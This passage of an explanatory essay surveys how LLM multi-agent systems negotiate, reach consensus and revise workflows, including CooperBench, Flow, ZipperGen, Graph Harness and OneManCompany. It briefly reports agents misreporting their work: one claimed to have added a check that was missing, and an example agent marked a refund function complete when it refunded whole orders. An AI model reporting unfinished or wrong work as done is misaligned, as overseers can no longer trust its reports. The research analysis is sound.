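With ten possible bidders, this takes at most one announcement, ten bids and one award. The announcing agent is a manager only for this task, and may be bidding for another agent's task at the same time. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) considers this a real negotiation, because each side judges the other from its own point of view and both have to choose the match.

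The deadline guarantees only that the bidding ends. If nobody bids, the manager may keep announcing the task unless the developer limits the number of announcements. A winner can also split its task and announce the parts, so the developer needs to limit how many times a task can be subdivided. The protocol determines who will write the refund function, but not what the shop should do about partial refunds, unless the bids include proposed solutions.

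Agents that disagree about what to do can negotiate using the monotonic concession protocol, which the computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin set out in their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*. Two agents make offers at the same time. In each later round, each agent must either repeat its offer or make one that is better for the other side. If neither concedes, the negotiation ends without a deal.

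Suppose the refund worker wants the checkout page to store ten details about each order, while the checkout worker wants two, to keep the page fast. The smallest possible concession is one detail, so the gap of eight can shrink at most eight times, and the negotiation must end within about eight rounds. The offers may also cross. If the refund worker is at six and the checkout worker is at five, and both concede one detail, they swap positions, as happened with formats X and Y. The protocol treats crossed offers as a deal and picks one of them at random.

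Negotiation under this protocol always ends, but it can end without an agreement, as early as the second round if both agents refuse to concede. The protocol also requires each agent to rank the possible deals, which is easy for some details and much harder for refund policies. A language model told never to withdraw a concession may do so anyway, so the program that relays messages should check each offer and reject any that breaks the rule.

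AutoGen, one of the toolkits on OneManCompany's list, has no such rule in its ordinary group chat. The agents share a conversation, and the software picks the next speaker, either in rotation or by asking a language model. In the original version, a chat stopped after ten rounds unless the developer chose another number. Since Microsoft rewrote the toolkit in 2025, a chat has no limit until the developer sets one. The developer can also have the chat stop when an agent writes a certain word, such as "APPROVE", but then one agent's approval ends the discussion.

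*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) lists three common ways to end a discussion between agents: after a maximum number of rounds, when their answers are close enough, or when something external such as the budget runs out. Only the second produces an agreed answer, and it may never happen. A sensible developer would combine them and decide what happens if the agents reach a limit before they agree, for example that a named agent makes the decision. AutoGen allows this, and a developer could build a contract net with it. OneManCompany's criticism is fair for group chats that stop at a limit without a decision, but not for AutoGen as a whole.

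### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) used a very easy task to test whether agents nearly always agree even without a guarantee that they will. Each agent received a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of these starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short explanation, read the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

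A one-line program could solve this by having every agent adopt the lowest number from the first round. The language models had to find such a rule themselves, and only 41.6% of the 600 runs without saboteurs ended in a valid agreement. Most failures were timeouts. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, and groups of sixteen 33.3%.

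Warning agents that saboteurs might be present also made agreement harder, even when there were none. Qwen3-14B's agents succeeded 59.1% of the time with the warning, compared with 75.4% without it, and took twice as long. Real saboteurs did more damage, mainly by stopping the group from agreeing at all. They rarely tricked it into accepting a bad number.

Both models are small and much weaker than those developers use for long projects in 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The voting rule may also have added to the timeouts, because a group could settle on one number and still run out of time if too few of its members voted to stop.

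In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) removed the voting. Their agents ran on an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, and exchanged numbers for a set number of rounds, after which the researchers checked whether all the honest agents held the same number. Without saboteurs, fifteen honest agents agreed in seven of ten trials with 10 rounds, eight of ten with 20 and nine of ten with 30. The samples are tiny, but the results fit the coin-tossing example, in which more time makes agreement more likely but never certain. With six saboteurs, the honest agents never agreed, however many rounds they had.

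In theory, the group should have coped with six saboteurs, since a classic result shows that a suitable protocol exists as long as saboteurs make up less than a third of the participants. But the result only helps if the agents follow such a protocol, and agents that simply try to be helpful don't.

The researchers then added a simple rule from the older literature. Before an agent saw the proposals, a program sorted them and removed the highest few and the lowest few. Agreement rose to about 100%. In one test with no saboteurs, the rule removed six numbers from each end, and the agents agreed in all ten trials, compared with six out of ten without it. The saboteurs in these experiments proposed extreme numbers, which the rule removes, so cleverer ones might have got round it. The rule also needs answers that a program can sort, so the web shop couldn't use it to choose a refund policy.

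### Agreeing to do different things

Agents that divide a project need to agree on the same answer and also choose different tasks that fit together. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities by placing 4, 8 or 16 agents in a network where each could write only to its neighbours. After a limited number of rounds, each agent gave its final answer, and a run counted as solved only if every agent was right. The table shows how often three of the ten models tested succeeded.

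| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose the same value, 0 or 1 | 100% | 99% | 85% |
| Elect exactly one leader | 96% | 89% | 56% |
| Form pairs, leaving out nobody who could still pair up | 55% | 75% | 20% |
| Join a different group from every neighbour | 58% | 62% | 20% |
| Choose coordinators so that every link has one, with none to spare | 40% | 73% | 7% |

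The models did well on the first two tasks, where one agent can suggest an answer and the rest can pass it on. They did much worse when each agent's right answer depended on what its neighbours chose. The group task most resembles dividing up work, since neighbours have to take different roles, and even the best model failed it more than a third of the time. Since the models were good at electing a leader, a compromise might be for the agents to negotiate only about who leads and then let that agent divide the work.

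The transcripts show some of what went wrong. Agents often agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. Others adopted a strategy but never told their neighbours. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them, including mistakes about the shape of the network. But some agents noticed a conflict between two others and helped to resolve it.

In a separate test, the researchers increased the network to 100 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and success fell to almost zero on every task. The strict scoring explains part of the drop. If each agent independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, 16 agents would all be right 72% of the time, and 100 agents only 13%. But a single error can also ruin a real project. For example, one worker that saves prices in pounds can spoil the accounts for everyone.

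In the 2026 workshop paper *LAMAS*, Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues argue that agents can negotiate coherent behaviour only in small groups, and that developers can't foresee which common goal the agents will settle on. They propose an organisation that has defined positions and rights and can change its own structure during the work. They don't test the claim about group size, but it agrees with the results from the number game and AgentsNet.

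### Two programmers and one codebase

The most realistic of these experiments is *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Stanford and the software company SAP. It contains 652 tasks based on twelve real open-source projects. Each task gives two agents one feature each to add to the same code. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same places. Each agent works on its own copy of the code and can't see the other's, but they can message each other at any time. When both have finished, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

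Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller test with 46 easier tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Each agent could take at most 100 actions, so all of these runs ended, but the agents stopped with work that didn't fit together. They used up to a fifth of their actions on messages, yet did no better overall than pairs that couldn't communicate. The messages did reduce conflicting edits. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the edits conflicted 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Mentioning exact files and line numbers also helped.

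Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where to edit from what to build. In one of their cases, two agents carefully divided up the lines of a file but never discussed which values their code should use. The web shop's workers could make the same mistake if they agreed to edit separate halves of a file, but one saved prices in pence and the other in pounds.

The researchers also read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, an agent had been told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. In the remaining 26%, communication broke down, for example when an agent didn't answer a direct question.

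The set-up caused some of this. The partner couldn't check the promise about the missing code because the researchers had separated the two copies. Human programmers would normally look at each other's changes or run the combined tests before calling the work finished, and a developer could let agents do the same. The experiment also doesn't compare negotiation with a fixed workflow or a manager, so it shows only that two agents who negotiated did worse than one agent who didn't have to. The coding company Cursor tried agents of equal status on much larger projects and later replaced them with planners and workers.

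A few pairs negotiated well. They made specific proposals, and both sides confirmed the choice. For example, an agent might offer two complete ways to divide the work and ask its partner to pick one. The contract net requires a similar exchange, but these agents came up with it themselves, and most of the others did not.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Agents that reach agreement may still agree on something false. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied this in *Debate or Vote*, using debates in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. They had five agents either vote once without talking or debate before voting. The table gives the average accuracy over seven sets of questions. In the debates it covers, every agent could see all the others' answers.

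| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote only | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds, then vote | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

All of the gain came from voting, and longer debates did worse. The largest loss was in arithmetic, where Qwen's agents scored 99% by voting and 67% after three rounds of debate.

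Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent's opinion is like a bag of balls, with a colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then adds a ball for every answer it has seen, including its own. If five agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, three of their five answers will be right on average. Each bag will then hold an average of six balls out of ten for the right answer, so the average chance of drawing it is still 60%.

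The same calculation holds in every later round. Luck moves the share up in some debates and down in others, and it gradually settles as the bags fill up. The agents' beliefs therefore converge, but on average they end up no closer to the truth than they began. (Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.)

Voting makes better use of the same opinions. If five agents each have a 60% chance of being right and answer independently, the majority is right 68% of the time, because correct agents often outvote mistaken ones. After a debate, the agents' mistakes are more alike, so a vote corrects fewer of them.

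This model's weak point is its assumption that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. If right answers tended to come with better arguments, debate would help. The researchers tried an artificial version in which any agent that reached the right answer had to keep it, and accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. That version requires knowing the answers beforehand. A practical version, in which agents kept an answer if it had matched the previous majority, reached 75%, slightly below voting without debate. Debate did sometimes beat voting. On medical questions, for example, agents with different professional roles scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate and 82.4% by voting.

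These models were small, and most of the questions had short answers that a program could count. To vote on how to build a refund system, agents would first need a list of options, which might not include the best one.

In the forecasting study, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They asked agents in five arrangements to estimate the probability of each of 100 events on a prediction market, a site where people bet on the news. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

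| Arrangement | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Three stages in a fixed order | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Three separate forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with three specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Two rounds of debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Talk until forecasts nearly match, at most three rounds | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The agents that had to agree did worst. The fixed workflow did best, but it only roughly matched the market's score of 0.152. None of the differences is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The researchers estimate that they would need about 500 questions to confirm the poor result for forced agreement. The agents had no web search, so they had few new facts to tell each other.

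Two questions show how agreement can go wrong. One was whether the actress Renate Reinsve would receive an Oscar nomination, which she did. The market probability was 87%, and four of the arrangements gave between 83% and 87%, but the agents that had to agree started from different estimates and settled on 35%. The other question was about the price of oil. The debating agents gave a probability of 12% and the agreeing agents 15% to an outcome that occurred, while the other three arrangements gave between 55% and 85%. The researchers picked these two questions because the arrangements disagreed so much, so these two questions are not typical.

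Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how such a false consensus can build. One agent makes a confident mistake, a second repeats it, and each further agreement puts more pressure on the rest, even if none was very sure at first. They warn that the same can happen in a vote if agents can see how the others are voting. The risk is greater when no agent has the job of criticising the group's conclusions.

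The fixed workflow in the forecasting study had a different weakness. On a bet about an American football game, the other four arrangements had no useful information and gave a probability of 50%. The fixed workflow, which had three stages, gave 25%, and the event happened. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute this to the last stage treating the first two stages' analysis as evidence, however empty it was, and turning it into a forecast.

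## Workflows written or changed while the project runs

A language model can draw a workflow graph for each project and redraw it when something goes wrong, so a developer doesn't have to fix the graph in advance. Nobody has to foresee the refund problem, and the agents don't have to settle it by open-ended discussion. But the project might never end if the model can always change the plan.

### Selecting, generating and editing a graph

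Yue and colleagues distinguish three ways a system can adapt its graph to a particular run. It can select from one large graph that the developer prepared, switching off the parts the project doesn't need. It can also generate a new graph before work starts, or edit the graph while the agents are working.

Selection is the safest option because the developer can check every part in advance, but a system that only selects can't add a step for consulting the shop's owner. Generation could produce the five-task plan for the payment project, but that plan would be out of date as soon as the refund worker found out about partial refunds. Editing would let the system revise the plan at that point. Yue and colleagues recommend using the least flexible option that suits the work and reserving editing for projects in which early results reveal something the first plan could not have included.

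They also warn that editing needs stopping rules, such as a cap on the number of edits. Their survey lists ten representative systems that edit during a run, the earliest being ProAgent from 2023. By their classification, only AgentConductor has a hard limit on cost. It writes a graph, runs it and writes another until it has solved the problem or used up its budget. Two of the others count cost against a workflow's score, and the remaining seven don't take cost into account.

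AFlow, a program that searches for workflows automatically, runs before the developer puts a workflow into use. It picks a promising workflow, has a language model suggest a change, runs the new version on sample tasks and records its score and its cost in dollars. It then uses these results to decide which workflow to vary next, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The result is a fixed workflow, though no person designed it. The method suits repeated tasks that have reliable tests. But *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a well-designed graph may fail because of wrong intermediate results or broken tools. And a one-off project, such as a shop changing its payment provider, has no sample projects to search over.

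### Flow: a model that rewrites the plan

Niu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Flow*, describe a system of the same name that edits its graph during a run. They published it in January 2025, fifteen months before OneManCompany. Flow stores a plan as a dictionary with one entry for each task. In the web shop, an entry might look like this:

```
"refund function": {
    requirement:         "refund any amount of an order"
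    status:              "not started"
    data:                none yet
    unfinished parents:  1
    children:            ["customer-service screen"]
    agent:               "payments programmer"
}
```

A task can start when its count of unfinished parents reaches zero. Whenever a task finishes, the program stores its output under "data" and subtracts one from each child's count. If two tasks are ready at once and need the same agent, the program copies the agent.

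A language model writes several candidate plans, and Flow picks the one with the highest parallelism, which is the number of tasks divided by the number of steps when every task starts as early as it can. The shop's original plan has five tasks and takes four steps, so its parallelism is 1.25. If the model left out the dependencies among the first four tasks, the plan would run all four at once and then the full test, for a parallelism of 2.5. Flow would pick this plan over the original, although an agent can hardly build the checkout page without the payment module. Niu and colleagues accept that correctness is hard to check at this stage and rely on later revisions to fix errors.

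They justify the preference with a theorem. If every task has the same chance of failing, and a failed task blocks those that depend on it, then adding a dependency lowers the expected number of completed tasks. For example, with a 10% chance of failure, a task with one prerequisite gets done 81% of the time, and a task with two separate prerequisites about 73%. But the theorem assumes that the task would go just as well without the extra prerequisite, which is true only of unnecessary dependencies.

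If two plans tie, Flow picks the one with the lower "dependency complexity", which is the standard deviation of the number of arrows at each task. This formula measures how unevenly the arrows are spread, so a plan in which everything depends on everything else can score very low. The researchers intended it to favour simpler plans. They compare two plans with the same four tasks and the same parallelism, and call the one with three arrows simpler than the one with five. But their formula gives 0.87 for the plan with three arrows and 0.50 for the plan with five, so Flow would choose the more complicated one.

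When a task ends, Flow starts no new ones and waits for those still running to finish. A language model then reads the whole plan and all the results so far, and checks whether they are good enough for the final goal. If not, it writes new candidate plans, in which it can add, remove, reword or rerun tasks, or give them to other agents. Flow chooses among these plans by the same rule as before. This process repeats until every task is complete, and Niu and colleagues set no limit on the number of revisions. They note that the model needs to see everything to revise the plan, which becomes a problem as the project's history grows.

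The researchers compared Flow with AutoGen, MetaGPT and CAMEL, in which two agents work in turns. They used three tasks: programming gobang, a five-in-a-row board game; writing 20 or 30 slides on reinforcement learning; and building a conference website. Each system did each task five times, and the researchers marked every result on three yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the program ran. The table shows the percentage of criteria met with GPT-4o-mini.

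| System | Game | Slides | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 60 | 67 | 73 |
| CAMEL | 27 | 66 | 53 |
| MetaGPT | 73 | 60 | 80 |
| Flow | 100 | 100 | 80 |

The scores can be high even when a program fails at its task. In four of its five attempts at gobang, MetaGPT produced noughts and crosses instead, but it still scored 73% because the programs ran and responded to the player. Fifty people who ranked the results gave MetaGPT's game an average of only 1.24 out of 4, while Flow's got the full 4. Flow also came first on all three tasks with the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both models were cheap and long obsolete by late 2026, and a current model could probably do any of these tasks without a team.

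This comparison doesn't show whether rewriting the plan helped, since Flow differs from the other systems in many ways. In a more useful experiment, the researchers ran Flow with and without revisions, randomly deleting the output of some tasks before the next agent received it. Without revisions, the next agent carried on as though nothing were missing. Revisions raised the score from 46% to 87% for the website, from 0% to 93% for the game and from 67% to 93% for the slides.

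These are large gains, even with only five runs for each figure. But a deleted output can be replaced by doing the task again, so a fixed workflow with a check and a retry after each task might have done as well. The refund problem is harder because a retry won't add the missing feature, and because a finished task has to change. In runs without deleted outputs, the revisions also lengthened the work on the slides from 53 to 83 seconds and on the game from 60 to 72, but didn't change the time taken for the website.

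### A workflow language that rules out deadlock

Flow's plans say which task follows which, but not exactly who sends what to whom. When agents run at the same time and exchange messages, one of them can easily end up waiting for a message that nobody will send. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, present a language in which this can't happen. A message sequence chart is a standard drawing from telecommunications, with a vertical line for each participant and arrows between the lines for messages. In the researchers' system, ZipperGen, a person or a language model writes the whole exchange as one text. Part of the payment project might look like this in simplified form:

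```
Refund worker:  find out whether partial refunds are possible
if not possible  (the refund worker decides)
    Refund worker → Owner:      the options
    Owner:                      choose one
    Owner → Refund worker:      the choice
    Owner → Checkout worker:    the choice
Checkout worker:  finish the page
```

ZipperGen turns this text into a separate program for each participant. The checkout worker should wait for the owner's choice only if partial refunds are impossible, but it can't see what the refund worker has found out. ZipperGen therefore requires each decision to be made by one named participant, here the refund worker, and automatically adds a message that sends the result to everyone involved. The checkout worker's program then waits for the refund worker's yes or no, waits for the owner's choice if necessary, and finishes the page.

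Deadlock can't occur because all the programs come from the same text. Every step before the earliest unfinished one is done, so if that step is to receive a message, someone has already sent it. At least one participant can therefore always continue. Two workers can't each wait for the other to go first, because one of their messages comes first in the text. Bollig and colleagues prove that any partly completed run can be extended to a complete one, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

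The proof assumes that every loop ends. A developer can limit a loop with a counter, as the researchers do in an example where two models discuss a diagnosis for a maximum number of rounds. But a counter doesn't help if a model call hangs, and the proof does not show that calls return. If the refund worker's model never answers, the checkout worker will wait forever, even though the participants are not waiting for each other in a circle. The researchers leave timeouts for such calls to future work.

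In ZipperGen, a planning model can write the workflow while the system is running. ZipperGen then checks the workflow's grammar, its data types and whether each participant has the information it needs, and rejects an invalid workflow before any agent acts on it. Every workflow that passes is free of deadlock, so the planner doesn't need to be good at avoiding it.

The researchers tried this with a very small task. The planner had to divide the calculation (2−4)×(2+3) + 3/(3−*x*) among three calculator agents, with *x* equal to 2 or 3. They told the planner to make the whole answer 0 when *x* was 3, since the formula would then divide by zero. Each model had ten cases and up to eight attempts at each.

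| Planning model | Valid at first attempt | Valid within eight | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow every time but got only six answers right. In the workflows that gave wrong answers, the planner had set only the division to 0, which makes the whole formula equal −10. The agents carried out these workflows without deadlock. GPT-4o mini, the model behind Flow's best scores, never produced a valid workflow, though the prompt contained no worked example. Newer models would presumably do better, but ten sums are not enough to judge whether a planner could organise a software project in this language.

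### Graph Harness: a plan that nobody may edit

Hanging calls are easier to handle if every task has a time limit. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes a design, Graph Harness, that includes such limits. A planner writes a graph of tasks, a scheduler runs it, and neither the scheduler nor the agents may add, remove or reconnect tasks. To change the structure, the planner must issue a new version of the plan. Anyone investigating a mistake can then see which version the agents were following.

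A separate part of the system deals with failures, in three stages:

1. It retries the task.
2. It changes the task's settings, such as its instructions or its access to a service, and leaves the graph as it is.
3. It asks the planner for a new version.

It may not skip a stage. Wei wants to prevent a model from rewriting the whole plan because of a brief network fault, or from rewriting it repeatedly without progress. In an informal review of 70 open-source projects, Wei found endless recovery attempts in three of the four projects built on flexible graphs and in none of the seven built on state machines, which allow only certain moves between defined states. These samples are small, and Wei admits that another reviewer might have classified the projects differently.

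Wei argues that any valid plan ends if each task has a time limit and a maximum number of retries, and if waiting for a person also has a limit. If each of the shop's five tasks may take up to an hour and be retried twice, the tasks can run for at most 5 × 3 = 15 hours, plus any time spent waiting for the owner. A model call that never returns counts as a failure after an hour. But the theorem covers only one version of the plan. Each new version restarts the count, and the theorem doesn't limit the number of versions.

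Accepted results can also be wrong. If each of five checks has an independent 95% chance of being right about the work it passes, Wei's formula guarantees only a 77% chance that all five results are correct.

When the paper appeared, nobody had tested the design and Wei had no working system. Wei calls the work a position paper and design proposal, and describes experiments for others to run. So far, then, there is no evidence for the claim that frozen plans make agents more reliable. Wei also concedes that the design is a poor fit for open-ended work such as "investigate the outage and fix whatever is broken", because a planner can't list the tasks before the investigation.

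### Revising the payment project

When the refund problem appears, with tasks 1 and 2 already accepted, the planner can't write a full new plan yet, because the remaining tasks depend on what the owner decides. Its first revision should therefore stop work on refunds and add a question to the owner. Suppose the owner chooses to refund in full and charge again. The plan then looks like this:

| Task | Change | Starts after |
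|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment module | kept, already accepted | |
| 2. Checkout page | kept, but task 7 will alter it | |
| 3. Refund function | cancelled | |
| 4. Customer-service screen | kept | 8 |
| 5. Full test and switch-over | kept, with a return of one item out of three added to the test | 4 and 7 |
| 6. Owner chooses a solution | added | |
| 7. Ask for consent at checkout | added | 6 |
| 8. Refund in full and charge again | added | 6 |

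Flow could make all of these changes if one of its agents had a way to reach the owner. But its rule for choosing plans favours parallelism. If the planner also offered a plan in which tasks 7 and 8 started without waiting for the owner, the five unfinished tasks would take three steps instead of four. Parallelism would rise from 1.25 to 1.67, so Flow would choose that plan, even though it ignores the owner's answer.

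ZipperGen's validator should catch one version of this mistake. If task 8 uses the owner's choice as an input, the refund worker can't start until it has received that choice. But if the planner leaves the owner out and assumes a second charge, the workflow is still valid.

In Graph Harness, the refund function would fail, and the system would have to retry it and adjust its settings before it could request a new plan. Neither step would help, because the provider doesn't offer partial refunds. The planner would then issue a second version of the plan that included the question to the owner, and probably a third once the answer arrived. If the owner were on holiday and didn't answer within the time limit, the system would cancel the question.

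### Whether a changing plan can have guarantees

A workflow can adapt and still offer guarantees, because a guarantee can apply to each version of a plan and the developer can limit the number of versions. If Graph Harness allowed three versions of five tasks each, with the same limits as before, the tasks would run for at most 45 hours, and the project would be certain to end as long as writing the plans and waiting for the owner also had time limits. ZipperGen's planner can be one step in a larger workflow, so a developer could apparently put it in a loop with a maximum number of rounds and get a new deadlock-free plan each time. AgentConductor already combines a changing graph with a fixed budget, and OneManCompany's state machine is another attempt to combine adaptability with guarantees.

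There is much less evidence that such a combination works well. Flow rewrites plans and has been tested in experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that a run will end. ZipperGen has a proof and working software, but its planner has been tried only on arithmetic. Graph Harness has an argument for termination but no software.

Letting a plan change more also means that less of it can be checked in advance, a conflict that Yue and colleagues count among the field's open problems. Limits on the number of versions make this conflict worse. Suppose the provider forbids second charges, the owner switches to store credit, and the accountant then objects. With a limit of three versions, the project would stop there, on time and without deadlock, but customers would still have no way to return one shirt out of three.

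## OneManCompany: how its task tree works and what its guarantees cover

OneManCompany criticises both fixed workflows and free negotiation. It describes a system in which the team and the plan can change at any point in a project, and claims that this system always terminates and never deadlocks. If so, the system combines Flow's freedom to rewrite a plan with the kind of guarantee that Graph Harness offers only in theory. Most of the design is sensible, but the published rules are not enough to prevent deadlock.

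### The staff

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Skills to Talent*, structured the framework as a company. The user is the chief executive (CEO) and the only human in it. Every company starts with four agents. The chief operating officer (COO) divides projects into tasks and reviews the results, and the human resources manager hires other agents. The executive assistant passes on the CEO's requests and checks finished projects before the CEO sees them. The chief sales officer is meant to deal with clients, although OneManCompany's *Architecture* page still lists orders from outside clients as planned.

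In the payment project, the shop's owner would be the CEO. OneManCompany's agents have a tool for referring a decision to the CEO. This is an improvement on ChatDev and MetaGPT, which had no step for asking the owner anything.

Each agent below the CEO is an "employee" that combines a Talent, which is a package of instructions, skills and tools, with a Container, which is the program that runs it. A Container can be built on Claude Code, the LangGraph toolkit or a simple script. Every Container connects to the company through the same six interfaces, which cover running a task, queuing tasks, exchanging events, storing memory, assembling the model's context and running checks before and after the work. A developer can therefore put agents from different makers on one project.

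When a project needs an ability that nobody in the company has, the human resources agent searches an online Talent Market and gives the CEO a ranked shortlist. Candidates come in three kinds. Some are established open-source agents that people have packaged. Others start as a written role description from a public collection, and the system adds suitable skills. The system assembles the third kind entirely from downloaded skills to fit the job. These make up only about 20% of the shortlist because they have had no community review. The CEO makes the final choice. In the shop example, the owner might pick a payments programmer this way. Puppeteer, by contrast, could choose only among the agents it already had.

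Yu and colleagues criticise systems that define agents by a role description alone, because such agents may claim abilities they lack. Their own second kind of candidate also starts from a role description, so whether it avoids this problem depends largely on whether the skills added to it work.

The company can also dismiss employees. The human resources agent reviews each employee after every three projects. Three failed reviews in a row lead to an improvement plan, and one more failure leads to removal. A poor employee can therefore stay for twelve projects, so the procedure doesn't help a shop that needs a payments programmer only once. After each project, the COO also collects lessons and adds them to the instructions for later ones. A lesson such as "Check what the provider supports before designing refunds" would be useful, but the shop would get it only after its own project had ended.

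### Explore, execute, review

Work repeats in a cycle of three stages. First, a supervising agent, usually the COO, splits a task and chooses an employee for each part. Second, the employees do the work. Third, a supervisor accepts or rejects each result, and a rejection sends the system back to the first stage with a record of what went wrong. In this cycle, agents can take five kinds of action: split a task, assign it, recruit an employee, review a result, or start a new round from the top with a changed strategy.

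Yu and colleagues call the cycle a tree search and compare it with Monte Carlo tree search, the method AFlow uses to look for good workflows and many game-playing programs use to choose moves. In the usual form of the method, a Go program builds a tree of possible moves and judges a move by simulating the rest of the game many times. It chooses which branch to try next using a formula that favours branches that have done well and branches it has explored little.

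In OneManCompany, an employee assigned to the refund function actually writes it instead of simulating the work. A language model, rather than a formula, decides what to try next after reading the state of the project and the employees' records, and a supervisor's verdict replaces the numerical score. Yu and colleagues acknowledge these differences and say the resemblance is only structural, since both methods grow a tree step by step and use evaluations to guide the next step.

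A Go program can compare thousands of continuations before it makes a move, whereas OneManCompany tries one way of splitting a task and looks for another only if a reviewer rejects the result. If a clumsy plan produces an acceptable result, the system doesn't look for a better one.

The paper writes the supervisor's decision as π(T) = σ, where T is the current tree, π is the policy for choosing actions, and σ is the resulting list of actions, such as "split this task into these parts and give the first to this employee". After each round, an update rule improves the policy without training any model. It gives the supervising model more to read, namely the results, costs and verdicts so far, along with revised employee profiles and procedures.

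### What the tree contains

Each node of the tree is a task with five entries of its own. Halfway through the payment project, the node for the refund function might look like this:

```
description    refund any amount of an order
employee       payments programmer
status         processing
result         none yet
cost so far    $0.40
```

Each node also refers to two records that the whole tree shares. One describes the workforce, including everyone's skills, workload and past performance. The other covers the remaining money, tokens and time.

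Two kinds of arrow connect the nodes. A decomposition arrow runs from a task to each of its subtasks, and every subtask has exactly one parent. A dependency arrow runs from a task to another task that must wait for it. Whenever an agent adds an arrow, the program checks that the two kinds of arrow together form no cycle.

A task is always in one of nine states. The descriptions below combine OneManCompany's guide, *Task Management*, with *Task Lifecycle States*, an instruction file for agents that uses the same nine states.

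| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | nobody has started it |
| Processing | an employee is working on it |
| Holding | paused, waiting for subtasks or for outside input |
| Completed | the employee reports that it is done |
| Accepted | the supervisor has approved the result |
| Finished | closed |
| Failed | the attempt went wrong or the supervisor rejected it; a retry is possible |
| Blocked | a task it depends on has failed |
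| Cancelled | called off for good |

Only finished and cancelled are terminal, meaning that a task can't leave them. Two rules determine when a task may start and when it counts as resolved:

```
ready(v):      v is pending, and every task it depends on
               is accepted or finished

resolved(v):   if v has no subtasks:  v is accepted or finished
               if v has subtasks:     every one of them is resolved
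```

The second rule ignores nodes the system creates for its own purposes, such as requests for a review. Each employee runs one task at a time, taking ready tasks in the order they arrived.

A review gate separates "completed" tasks from "accepted" ones. The project's guide is inconsistent about this gate. It says that the COO reviews what employees produce, but also that single-step tasks are "auto-accepted on completion", and it labels every subtask in its example as single-step. In the paper, acceptance always requires a supervisor's review.

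A parent task gets less scrutiny, because it moves automatically through completed and accepted to finished once all its subtasks are resolved. If one subtask saves prices in pence and another in pounds, each may pass its own review, and the parent will finish without anyone testing them together. The guide adds checks of the whole project by the executive assistant and the CEO, but such a mistake is harder to trace at that level.

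### The payment project in OneManCompany

The owner asks the company to move the shop to the new provider. The executive assistant passes the request to the COO, which splits it into the same five numbered tasks as before, under the same headings. The owner approves the new payments programmer, and the COO assigns the tasks. Once the COO accepts the payment module, the checkout page and the refund function are both ready to start, so two employees work on them at the same time.

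The payments programmer finds that the provider can't make partial refunds. It writes a function that refunds the whole order whatever amount is requested, and reports the task as completed. Work on the customer-service screen still can't start, because the COO hasn't accepted the refund function. The COO tests the return of one shirt from an order of three, sees that the customer gets all the money back, and rejects the work, so the task's status changes to failed.

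The COO then asks the owner, who chooses to refund in full and charge again. It returns the refund function to processing and splits it into tasks 7 and 8 of the revised plan in the previous section:

```
Move the shop to the new provider              holding
├── Taking payments                            finished
│   ├── 1. payment module                      finished
│   └── 2. checkout page                       finished
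├── Refunds                                    holding
│   ├── 3. refund function                     holding
│   │   ├── 7. ask for consent at checkout     processing
│   │   └── 8. refund in full, charge again    processing
│   └── 4. customer-service screen             pending, after 3
└── 5. full test and switch-over               pending, after 2 and 4
```

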